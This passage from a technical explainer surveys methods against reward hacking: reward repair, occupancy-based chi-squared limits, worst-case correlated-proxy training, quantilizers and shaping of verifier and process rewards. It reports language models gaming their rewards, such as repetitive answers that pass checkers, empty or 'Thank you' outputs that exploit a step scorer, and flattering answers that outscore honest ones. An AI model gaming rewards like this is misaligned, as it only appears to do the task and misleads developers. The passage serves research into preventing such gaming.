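1. Train an agent on the current reward, which is the proxy plus the latest correction.
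2. Collect runs from this agent and from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person to compare each of the agent's runs with each of the reference policy's runs.
4. Learn the correction afresh from all the comparisons so far.

The trained agent goes wherever the current reward is highest, so it tends to find the places where the reward is too high. The reference policy provides a baseline for comparison.

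The answers still don't determine how to change the reward. Suppose an agent has to choose one of four doors, the reference policy always takes door 3, and the proxy reward for door 1 is badly wrong.

| Door | True reward | Proxy | Proxy with door 1 lowered | Proxy with door 3 raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

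An agent trained on the proxy takes door 1, and the person says that door 3 is better. The proxy can be repaired by lowering the reward for door 1 or by raising the reward for door 3. Either repair puts door 3 ahead of door 1 by 3 points, so both fit the person's judgement equally well. But the agent moves on to door 4, the best one, only if the repair lowers the reward for door 1. If it raises the reward for door 3, the agent copies the reference policy and never tries door 4.

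The method therefore learns g by minimising a loss with three terms. Let g(τ) be the discounted total of the corrections along a run.

- The first term is the usual measure of fit, so proxy plus correction should predict the person's answers.
- The second term covers pairs that the original proxy ranks as the person does. It penalises g(τ)² for both runs, which discourages changes to a reward that already gives the right order.
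- The third term covers pairs that the original proxy ranks wrongly. It penalises g(τ)² only for the run the person preferred.

Changes to the preferred run's reward are thus penalized and changes to the other run's are not, so lowering the worse run's reward explains a disagreement with the smallest penalty. In the experiments, the weight on the last two terms was 10 divided by the number of pairs in the second group, so it shrank as the number of such pairs grew.

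This preference for lowering rewards works well when the proxy's rewards are too high, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say is true in most known cases of reward hacking. It can fail if the proxy gives something good too low a reward. If the true reward for door 2 were 9, the repaired agent would still settle on door 4. The person would confirm that door 4 is better than door 3, and no comparison would involve door 2.

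### Two kinds of guarantee

One set of theorems covers a version of the method with an additional safeguard. In each round, this version finds the policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far, and identifies the pair whose comparison would be most informative. It compares the trained agent with the reference policy if that comparison would be as informative to within a constant factor. Otherwise, it compares the most informative pair.

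The total regret over T rounds then grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound on average regret per round. This bound matches, up to constants, that of an earlier method that learns from comparisons without a proxy. The theorems assume that the true return is a weighted sum of known features, that the features and weights are bounded, and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. One theorem also assumes known dynamics, while the other allows them to be learned in an environment with finitely many states and actions.

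Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the version for known dynamics in three random environments with six states each, and regret did grow more slowly than √T. To get useful results, they had to let the method rule out policies on much less evidence than the theorem requires, because otherwise it would not rule out any in a feasible number of rounds. In larger tasks with neural networks, finding the most informative pair is intractable, so they turned the safeguard off for their main experiments. The regret bounds therefore don't apply to the version they tested on realistic tasks.

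For the version without the safeguard, they prove the weaker result that if a round produces the same policy as the round before, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. This is because the policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so each of its runs scores at least as high under that reward as every run of the reference policy. The repaired reward is also consistent with every answer the person gave, so the person must rank these runs the same way.

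The guarantee holds only if training finds an optimal policy and the person compares every possible pair of runs without error. The person must also judge each run by how much value its actions gave up compared with the best available actions, not by its total reward. The simulated people in the main experiments sometimes made mistakes and judged by total reward, so they didn't meet these conditions. When the conditions do hold, the repaired and true rewards are unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only for a set containing just the trained policy and the reference policy. If the reference policy acts at random, the result is guaranteed only to be no worse than random behaviour.

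### How well the repair worked

The experiments used the same four tasks. In each round, the simulated person compared every run of one policy with every run of the other, so 79 runs of each gave 6,241 comparisons in the pandemic task.

| Task | Reference policy | Comparisons per round | Steps in each run compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Imitates a few drives by a model of human driving | 361 | 300 |
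| Tomatoes | Learned to water only some of the plants | 361 | 100 |
| Glucose | Imitates a few runs of a standard insulin controller | 1,521 | 1,920 |
| Pandemic | Imitates strategies governments used | 6,241 | 192 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method, reward repair, with five others. One optimised the original proxy while staying near the reference policy. Two learned a whole reward from comparisons, and two learned a correction to the proxy using the usual measure of fit. In each of these pairs, one method also kept the agent near the reference policy. With three runs per method, reward repair matched or beat all five in every task by the end. After two updates, it was well ahead in three tasks, but in the traffic task it only matched one of the methods that learned a whole reward.

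Three runs are few when results vary this much, so the researchers added six more for each method that learned from comparisons. Reward repair then did significantly better than all the others in at least one round of each task except traffic. This standard is fairly lenient because reward repair had several rounds in which to meet it. Still, no other method did significantly better than reward repair in any round after the first comparisons.

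The repaired rewards also gave steadier results from round to round. The other methods sometimes reached a good policy and then lost it as more answers came in. This is a problem for a designer who cannot measure the true reward, because they would not know in which round to stop.

Both new parts of the method mattered. Without the two extra terms in the loss, results were worse and less stable in all four tasks. Adding those terms to the other two correction methods let them match its results only in the traffic task.

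Performance was largely unchanged when the researchers replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised one, perhaps because a random policy still shows the person behaviour that the trained agent avoids. The proxy, however, did have to contain some information. In the tomato world, replacing it with a random neural network never led to near-optimal behaviour. The researchers suggest learning the whole reward from comparisons when the proxy is this uninformative.

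The repair also depended on how long the agent trained. In the glucose task, true performance eventually fell under longer training, possibly because the comparisons had corrected only the mistakes that agents found within the original training time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore suggest training any new agent for the same number of steps as the agents used during the repair. This would not protect against a more capable agent that finds the remaining mistakes sooner.

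### Whether people can supply the answers

In the reward repair experiments, a program answered every comparison by calculating the hidden true reward and applying the Bradley–Terry formula. At one minute per comparison, a person would need 104 hours for a single round of the pandemic task. The program made only random errors. Performance in the tomato world got worse when the researchers doubled the noise, so that a choice the program had got right 90 per cent of the time was now right only 75 per cent of the time. Systematic errors could do more harm, because repeating the question would not average them out.

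The tuning also used information that a designer wouldn't have. For every method that learned from comparisons, the researchers chose network sizes and learning rates using a set of comparisons that included runs from an agent trained on the true reward.

It is also unclear what people should compare. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people judge short fragments more by the quality of the decisions than by the reward collected, so the researchers used whole runs, or thirds of runs in the glucose task. But a judgement of a whole run doesn't show which of its hundreds of steps was at fault. People may also struggle to compare two courses of insulin treatment with 1,920 steps each.

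People can prefer behaviour that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model cannot reproduce this failure, because its labels are correct by definition. The tomato world has the same weakness, because the simulated person knew which plants were really watered. Someone who saw only what the robot sees at the sprinkler would think they all were and would prefer the runs that end there, so the comparisons would confirm the proxy's mistake.

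## Limiting how far a proxy is optimised

If people's comparisons contain the same errors as the proxy, they can't correct it. The designer can instead limit how far the agent's policy moves from a reference policy. In the tomato world, a robot that must stay close to an ordinary watering round can't spend its whole run in the sprinkler, even if nobody has noticed that the sprinkler is a problem.

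### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a guarantee for this approach from their definition of reward hacking, which assumes a correlated proxy. If someone records the proxy reward R̃ and the true reward R at each step while the reference policy runs, the correlation between the two records must be positive:

ρ = E[(R̃ − J̃)/σ̃ × (R − J)/σ] > 0.

Here J̃ and J are the average proxy and true rewards per step under the reference policy, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of those rewards, all with later steps discounted. Hacking means getting an average true reward below J. The definition doesn't constrain the proxy on steps that the reference policy never takes, so the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about them.

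The guarantee also needs a measure of how far the agent has moved. Let μ be the reference policy's occupancy measure (its share of time for each state and action) and μ′ the agent's. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ (μ′ − μ)² / μ,

added up over all states and actions. Dividing by μ makes rare behaviour expensive. If the agent spends 10 per cent of its time on something the reference policy does 1 per cent of the time, this adds 0.81 to the divergence. If the reference policy does it only 0.1 per cent of the time, it adds 9.8.

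The bound is

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)),

where each gain is the agent's average reward minus the reference policy's, in standard deviations of that reward. It holds for any agent that does nothing the reference policy never does.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The difference between the proxy and ρ times the true reward is the part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward, and its variance is 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to another can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times √χ². The proxy gain therefore exceeds ρ times the true gain by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

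Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If the χ² divergence is 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 0.375. At a divergence of 6.25 the bound is 0, and at 9 it is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen or risen. By the same inequality, the proxy gain can't exceed √χ², so a gain of 1.5 requires a divergence of at least 2.25, where the bound is 0.75.

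The agent can't maximise the true reward directly, but it can maximise the right-hand side. This amounts to maximising the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.8, λ is 0.6 standard deviations of the proxy, and with a perfect correlation the penalty disappears.

### Why limits on single actions can fail

Developers of language models already use a penalty of this kind, but it usually compares the probabilities of actions, not the shares of time spent in different states. Such a penalty can stay low while small changes in each action add up. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

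An example that Laidlaw and colleagues constructed for a proof shows the effect. An agent starts in one of four rooms, and runs never end. The only possible move is from room 3 to room 4. The discount factor is 0.99. In room 3, the reference policy makes this move with probability 0.01 at each step, and a second policy does so with probability 0.02.

| Room | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy's share of time | Second policy's share of time |
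|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 5% | 6.7% |

The correlation is 0.8, because the proxy matches the true reward 90 per cent of the time and reverses it the rest of the time. The second policy raises the average proxy reward by 0.033 and lowers the average true reward by the same amount. Its action probabilities are very close to the reference policy's, with an average KL divergence of 0.00013 per step. Even with a coefficient of 200, a KL penalty would be smaller than the proxy gain. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.011, so the penalty from the bound is 0.6 × √0.011, or about 0.064. This is larger than the proxy gain, so the second policy scores below the reference policy once the penalty is subtracted.

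A heavier penalty on actions would work in this environment, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any fixed penalty in a broad class that includes KL and chi-squared, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised score but lowers the true reward.

The two kinds of limit are the same for a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. This may be why penalties on actions have worked reasonably well for chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for models trained over several turns of conversation or with tools.

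### Estimating the divergence

In a large environment, a policy's occupancy measure has too many entries to list, so the method estimates the ratio μ′/μ with a discriminator, a neural network trained to tell whether a step came from the agent or the reference policy. If the agent takes a certain kind of step three times as often as the reference policy, three quarters of the examples of that step come from the agent, and a well-trained discriminator gives odds of 3 to 1, which equal the ratio. Averaging the ratio over the agent's steps and subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence.

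In occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), training alternates between the discriminator and the agent. The agent's reward for a step is

R̃ − (λ/√χ²) × ratio.

With λ = 0.6 and a divergence of 4, the agent's penalty is 0.3 for a step that both policies take equally often, and 3 for a step that the agent takes ten times as often as the other policy.

The ratio can become extremely large for steps that the reference policy almost never takes, and these steps matter most. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore capped the penalty for each step; without a cap, training crashed. Caps ten times larger or smaller made little difference. However, the reward for a step can outweigh a capped penalty even when the bound would rule that step out completely.

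### Results

The table adds the best true reward under each kind of limit to the scores given earlier for the four tasks.

| Task | Reference policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
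| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

With a limit on occupancy, the agents improved on the reference policy in every task. In the traffic and glucose tasks they achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward gave, but in the pandemic task they achieved only 21 per cent. Limits on actions prevented disaster in every task but brought essentially no improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks.

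In the language-model test, where a larger reward model stands in for the true reward, training without a limit lowered the score from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with the best chi-squared penalty instead raised it from 16.37 to 16.94, and the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The chi-squared penalty was also more reliable. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model, all five chi-squared runs won between 52 and 54 per cent of the time, while one of the five KL runs won only 12 per cent. A KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and under the original, so an answer that has become 1,000 times more likely counts as 6.9, compared with 1,000 in the chi-squared divergence.

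These results overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tried several values of λ and reported the one with the highest true reward. The choice of λ mattered a great deal. In the traffic task, a quarter of the best λ gave a true reward of −54,350, almost as bad as with no limit. In the glucose task, five times the best λ gave −113,300, well below the reference policy. In theory, a very strong penalty should reproduce the reference policy, so this failure probably came from errors in the estimated ratio.

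With the chi-squared penalty on occupancy, the best λ was 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation in all four tasks, although in the pandemic task this held only when the penalty compared the states visited and ignored actions. According to the theory, this λ is right for a correlation of 0.98. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but a designer who can't measure the true reward could reasonably start with 0.2 times the standard deviation.

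### Optimising for the worst correlated reward

The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, from April 2026, trains the agent for the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation, much as inverse reward design plans for the worst reward sampled from a posterior. The method also fixes the true reward's mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain under the worst of these rewards is

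ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²).

The worst reward also has a formula, so there is no need to search over rewards. This reward gives the agent credit for what the proxy rewards, in proportion to the correlation, and penalises everything else that the agent does more often than the reference policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is a safe underestimate of this quantity. The table compares the two for a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.5.

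| Chi-squared divergence | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.41 |
| 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.375 | −0.36 |

Both are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so they always agree on whether an agent is guaranteed to beat the reference policy. But they can rank two agents differently, so they can lead to different results in training.

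The researchers trained agents with nine assumed correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 and selected one for each task by its worst-case score, which can be calculated without the true reward. The next table compares these agents with ORPO agents at the same assumed correlation. The worst-case scores are in standard deviations of the reward, relative to the reference policy. The reference policies differ from those in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, so the true rewards can't be compared with those in the earlier table.

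| Task (assumed correlation) | Reference policy, true reward | ORPO, true reward | Worst-case method, true reward | ORPO, worst case | Worst-case method, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (0.3) | −1,004 | −689 | −750 | −51,300 | −268 |
| Pandemic (0.7) | −12.01 | −11.45 | −11.01 | −292,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (0.9) | −79,700 | −50,900 | −48,200 | −255 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes (0.4) | 5.96 | 0.16 | 8.24 | −9.2 | −1.4 |

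The worst-case method beat the reference policy on the true reward in all four tasks, and its worst-case scores were much better than ORPO's. It is less clear which of the two methods does better on the true reward. When the researchers chose λ by the true reward, ORPO scored −666 in the traffic task and 9.10 in the tomato task, better than the worst-case method in both. ORPO's other, poor result in the tomato task is also puzzling, since Laidlaw and colleagues had scored about 8 or more with similar values of λ.

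A more serious problem is that all the worst-case scores are negative. The reference policy scores exactly 0, because its gain and its divergence are both 0, so an agent that had maximised the worst case would score at least 0. By the method's own criterion, keeping the reference policy would have been safer in every task. The scores also leave out steps that never appeared in the reference policy's data, where the worst reward could be arbitrarily low.

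The results depended on the assumed correlation as much as ORPO's depend on λ. In the traffic task, only assumed correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 produced agents that beat the reference policy. Across the four tasks, 13 of the 36 agents did so. Selecting by worst-case score found a good agent for each task, so the score is useful for comparing agents, though it does not guarantee how well they perform.

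A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many implausible rewards. It scored −675 in the traffic task and −9.90 in the pandemic task, better than the general version in both. This advantage shrank when the researchers tested the agents on rewards that included features absent from training. The designer can also use the weights of the worst reward to see which features the agent is neglecting.

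### Quantilizers

Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a simpler limit. A quantilizer ranks the options that a reference policy might produce by the proxy, then picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, no option becomes more than ten times as likely as under the reference policy, so the quantilizer's average harm is at most ten times the reference policy's. This bound holds for any proxy, however poor, but it is useful only if the reference policy is very safe.

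If the proxy is correlated with the true reward, the chi-squared bound also applies. For a system that gives a single answer, picking from the top fraction q produces a divergence of 1/q − 1. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.8. Picking from the top 20 per cent raises the proxy by 1.40 standard deviations at a divergence of 4, which guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. Picking from the top 10 per cent raises it by 1.75 at a divergence of 9, but the lower bound on the true gain drops to about −0.06, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed.

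Quantilizers are easy to apply when a system can generate many complete answers and choose among them, but harder to apply to long tasks. Picking from the top tenth at each of a hundred steps could make a particular run 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it would be without this selection, so the designer would have to rank whole runs instead.

### Ensembles and uncertainty discounts

Other methods restrict the agent only where the proxy seems unreliable. One is an ensemble, in which the designer trains several reward models on the same kind of data and combines their scores cautiously, for instance by taking the lowest. In the language-model test in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, an ensemble raised the true score from 15.97 to 16.12, while the worst-case method reached 16.32 and the chi-squared penalty reached 16.51. An ensemble can improve the proxy itself,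 so a designer can also combine it with either of the other methods.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, treats two kinds of disagreement as signs that a reward is unreliable: disagreement among several networks that each estimate an action's value, and disagreement among the people who rate the action. The more disagreement there is of either kind, the less the agent relies on the reward. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking than with standard methods, but the tests used small grid worlds and three simulated annotators instead of people.

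The method assumes that the proxy's error is large only where the networks or the annotators disagree. In the corridor with the mistaken bonus at A, every network would soon learn that staying at A is worth 2.00 under the written reward. The networks would then agree completely, because their disagreement measures lack of experience and the agent has plenty of experience at A. Only disagreement among the annotators could reveal the mistake. If they all thought the plants looked watered from the sprinkler, the discount would be zero there too.

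A limit based on a reference policy doesn't have this weakness. It restricts unusual behaviour even when every model assigns a high probability to the behaviour being good and every person is confident that it is. However, it also restricts unusual behaviour that really is good.

### Measuring the correlation

The guarantee depends on ρ, and estimating ρ requires the true reward for at least some steps. Suppose an expert scores 100 steps of the reference policy and the sample correlation with the proxy is 0.8. A standard formula then gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.86. In the example with a proxy gain of 1.5 and a divergence of 4, using 0.72 instead of 0.8 reduces the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to about 0.15.

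This interval assumes that the steps are independent and that both rewards are roughly normally distributed. Rare disasters violate the second assumption. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward except in one state, where the true reward is lower by 30 standard deviations of the proxy. If the reference policy enters that state on one step in a thousand, the correlation is about 0.73. But a sample of 100 steps has a 90 per cent chance of missing the state. If it does, the designer would estimate a correlation of 1 and remove the penalty.

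For a reward model, the designer can use its average squared error instead of the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if this error is at most 20 per cent of the true reward's variance under the reference policy, the correlation is at least 0.8. Measuring the error still requires true rewards, which the human comparisons used to train most reward models don't supply directly.

### When the reference policy is poor

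The reference policy also limits what the agent can gain, because the agent can't learn to do anything that the reference policy never does. Suppose the reference policy in the corridor only paces between A and B. An agent that walks to Goal has to pass through C, where the reference policy never goes, so the divergence is infinite and the penalty rules out the walk.

Even if the reference policy does everything at least occasionally, a large improvement may be impossible to guarantee. With a correlation of 0.8, the guaranteed gain in standard deviations is at most half of √χ², so guaranteeing a gain of 2 standard deviations requires a χ² divergence of at least 16. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments in which some policy improves both rewards without doing anything the reference policy never does, yet the bound is never positive.

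This may explain the pandemic results. An agent that has to stay close to the government strategies behind the reference policy can't reach the much better policy found by training on the true reward, whatever the value of λ. Reward repair worked about as well with a random reference policy, but a limit on occupancy would then keep the agent close to random behaviour.

### Rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty can also fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, while its true reward is no better than that policy's.

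Suppose the proxy overrates an answer by more than t points with probability 1/t³, so errors above a million points have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Consider a language model that gives an answer with such an error to one prompt in a thousand and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference policy. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000 points, but the user gains nothing. The KL divergence is only about 0.03, because it depends on the logarithm of the change in probability. Picking the better of two ordinary answers gives a larger divergence, 0.19.

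The chi-squared divergence in this example is about a trillion and its square root is about a million, so the penalty easily exceeds the gain of 1,000 points. But the chi-squared bound requires the proxy to have a finite variance, which the heaviest-tailed distributions lack.

Kwa and colleagues showed that loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Heavy-tailed errors may matter more for proxies from outside the laboratory, such as profits or view counts, where a few extreme values often dominate the average.

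## Automatic checkers for language models: true reward or proxy

The guarantees in the previous section depend on how wrong a proxy can be, which a designer rarely knows. For some language model tasks, a program can check the result, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known answer or by running tests on a piece of code. Researchers call such a program a verifier, and they call training on its scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. "Verifiable" only means that a program can compute the score, so the score may still be a proxy. It is a true reward if the developer would accept every output that gets full marks.

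Whether a checker of final answers provides a true reward or a proxy depends on what the output is for. If the user only needs the number, the check comes close to a true reward. A student who wants to learn the method also needs correct steps, but the checker gives a sound derivation the same score as a lucky guess with made-up reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that verifiers are less robust than people often assume, because they encourage models to guess and fabricate reasoning.

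A checker can reward a correct answer that contains unwanted text. In one training run reported in *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a model began to write long, repetitive answers that the checker still marked as correct, and its accuracy collapsed within five training steps. Giving such answers a score of 0 hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the researchers' detector missed. The run also rewarded individual steps within an answer at double the usual strength, so the checker may not have been the only cause.

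### Shaping an outcome score

A final-answer check is a sparse reward. It gives a single number to a solution that can be thousands of words long, and that number doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. A process reward scores the individual steps. It can be shaping or a second proxy, depending on where the step scores come from.

Suppose the potential of an unfinished solution is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The training program can estimate it by having the model finish the solution several times and checking the results. If γ is 1, a step that raises the potential from 0.25 to 0.75 gets a reward of 0.5, and the step rewards in a solution add up to the last potential minus the first. These rewards add no new criterion for success, since every potential comes from the checker.

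The theorem requires the last potential to be 0. Setting it to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would also be safe, because the step rewards would then add the outcome score a second time, minus a constant. But if a neural network supplies the last potential, a persuasive wrong solution might end with a potential of 0.9, and the model would keep that 0.9 as a reward for being persuasive.

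Unlike potential-based shaping, bonuses for particular kinds of step can change the optimal policy. *HarnessMDP* (2026) shows this for a controller that decides when a language model should check or revise its work. If each check earned 0.1, a wrong solution with eleven checks would earn more than a correct one with none. The paper also proves that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy in this setting, but its experiments set all potentials to 0 and reward only the quality of the final result.

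Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, tested step rewards based on the checker's verdicts. They divided each solution to a maths problem into segments and estimated the potential at each boundary by making the model answer within about 16 tokens (words or parts of words). They compared their method with an earlier one, MRT, where a segment's bonus is the final score minus the potential at the start of the segment.

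The difference matters when a solution goes wrong and recovers. Suppose one correct solution has potentials of 0.5 and 0.75 at the start of its two segments. Its MRT bonuses are 0.5 and 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Another correct solution starts at 0.5, drops to 0 after a mistake, and rises to 0.75 before it reaches the answer. Its bonuses are 0.5, 1 and 0.25, for a total of 1.75. Potential differences would give both solutions a total of 0.5.

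Ai and colleagues therefore suspect that MRT teaches models to make mistakes on purpose. It would do so if the training program added up the bonuses over the whole solution. If the program credits each segment only with its own bonus, as in the formula they give, the bonus for a later recovery does not reward the mistake. In their experiment, the share of segments that lowered the potential jumped several times late in MRT training and declined steadily under their own method. This is consistent with their suspicion, but unstable training could produce the same pattern.

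### Giving up invariance on purpose

Ai and colleagues also wanted shorter solutions, which the answer checker doesn't reward. They multiply the potential at the end of each segment by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A long segment that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.75 then earns 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.175, while a very short one earns almost 0.25. The factor changes the optimal policy, as they acknowledge. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes the alternative of using a model's predictions about length as a potential, which would leave the objective unchanged.

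Instead of invariance, Ai and colleagues prove that correct solutions still score higher than wrong ones if α, the weight on the step rewards, is below 0.5. The potentials lie between 0 and 1, so a wrong solution earns at most α in total and a correct one earns at least 1 − α. They used an α of 0.3.

The table gives the average accuracy on five maths tests, with the average number of tokens per solution in brackets.

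| Model | Final answer only | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% (6,111) | 51.9% (4,632) | 54.7% (4,165) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% (5,416) | 57.1% (4,238) | 59.4% (3,765) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% (9,650) | 74.2% (8,295) | 77.5% (7,404) |

Compared with training on the final answer alone, accuracy rose by about 3 points and solutions became 23 to 32 per cent shorter. Training took 17 per cent more compute with eight segments per solution than with one. The length penalty needed careful tuning, because when its factor could fall to 0.7, the model learned to cut its reasoning short, which avoided the penalty but made performance collapse. The method also gives extra credit to words where the model's predictions were least certain, so the results don't show how much the potentials contributed.

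Even with exact potentials, the theorem covers only part of a typical training program. Many programs have the model write several answers to the same question, then subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divide by the spread of the group's rewards. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, applies potential differences in such a program. It presents the theorem as a reason for choosing that form, not as a guarantee for the whole system. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which uses the proof-checking program Lean, also makes limited use of the theory. The ideal potential would be the true value of a partial proof, which nobody can compute, so the paper uses it only as a guide to what a good step reward should look like.

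### When step scores are a second proxy

Other process rewards come from a neural network trained on human labels to score individual steps. It can score a step wrongly even when the final-answer checker is perfect, and adding the network's scores to the reward gives the model a second objective.

Cheng and colleagues trained such a network on a dataset in which people had marked steps as right or wrong. They then used different rewards to train a language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 8,000 maths problems. The table gives average scores on five tests.

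| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 |
| Sum of the step scores | About 30 |
| Lowest step score | 49.3 |
| Final answer | 48.3 |
| Lowest step score, plus the final answer for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

When the scores were summed, training collapsed after 25 training steps. The network gave high scores to passages that planned a solution and low scores to incorrect calculations, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. When only the lowest score counted, more planning couldn't make up for a bad calculation, and training remained stable for longer. But by training step 270, the model was exploiting another flaw by writing "Thank you" or nothing at all. The network gave these outputs high scores because it scored each solution step without information about whether anything would follow.

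Checking the final answer for only 800 of the problems prevented this. It also gave the highest average for all three language models in the study, though for this model the gain came mostly from a single test. On the other four tests, the combination averaged about 46 and each reward alone averaged about 45. The scores come from the best saved version of each model, so the 49.3 for step scores alone doesn't reflect the later failure. A developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. The benefit of the step scores was faster training, as models trained with them needed only about 30 per cent as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

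*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper from Amazon Science, addresses the same problem by comparing step scores only among solutions with the same outcome. A fluent but wrong solution then gets credit for its steps only relative to other wrong solutions. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added shaping component gives the model something new to exploit. The warning is fair for learned step scores, but an exact potential with the right final value gives an optimal agent nothing to exploit.

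### Another meaning of "reward shaping"

In training from human feedback, there is usually no checker, and the reward comes from a model of human preferences. Researchers in this field often use "reward shaping" to mean transforming that model's score, for example by capping it. This has little to do with potentials. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare several such transformations and propose

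r_RL = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))).

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, and r_ref is its score for an answer to the same prompt from the language model before reinforcement learning. The result lies between 0 and 1 and, under the Bradley–Terry model, is the probability that the new answer is better than the old one.

The transformation reduces the advantage of extreme scores. Suppose one language model always scores 1 point above the reference answers, while another scores 10 points above them on a fifth of prompts and 1 point below on the rest. The second has the higher average raw score, 1.2 against 1. After the transformation, the first averages 0.73 and the second only 0.42. Potential-based shaping could never reverse a ranking like this, so this kind of shaping deliberately gives up policy invariance.

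But the transformation can't correct a reward model that scores the wrong answer higher. If a flattering answer scores 2 points above the reference and an honest one scores 1 point above, the transformed scores are 0.88 and 0.73, so the flattering answer still scores higher. The method helps when the damage comes from optimizing for very high scores, or from the unstable training that such scores cause.

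In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma2-2B, for one pass through the data. Another language model compared its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length. After training on the raw score, the model won 0.1 per cent of comparisons. It won 70.8 per cent with the transformation and 67.0 per cent with scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. When scores were limited to within one standard deviation of their running average, it won 0 per cent, perhaps because that limit rises along with the scores. A fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking. The KL penalty in the main experiment was very weak, and a stronger one also helped, so the comparison with the raw score exaggerates what most developers would gain.

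The transformation barely improved the best version of the model during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less. In a second set of experiments with four language models, Qwen3-4B-Base showed no clear collapse without the transformation and benefited less from it. All the training data was dialogue.

A method can also involve both meanings of shaping. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a term in potential form to a learned reward model. This term does not correct the reward model's errors, just as the potentials in the corridor did not correct the mistaken bonus.

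### Tests for code

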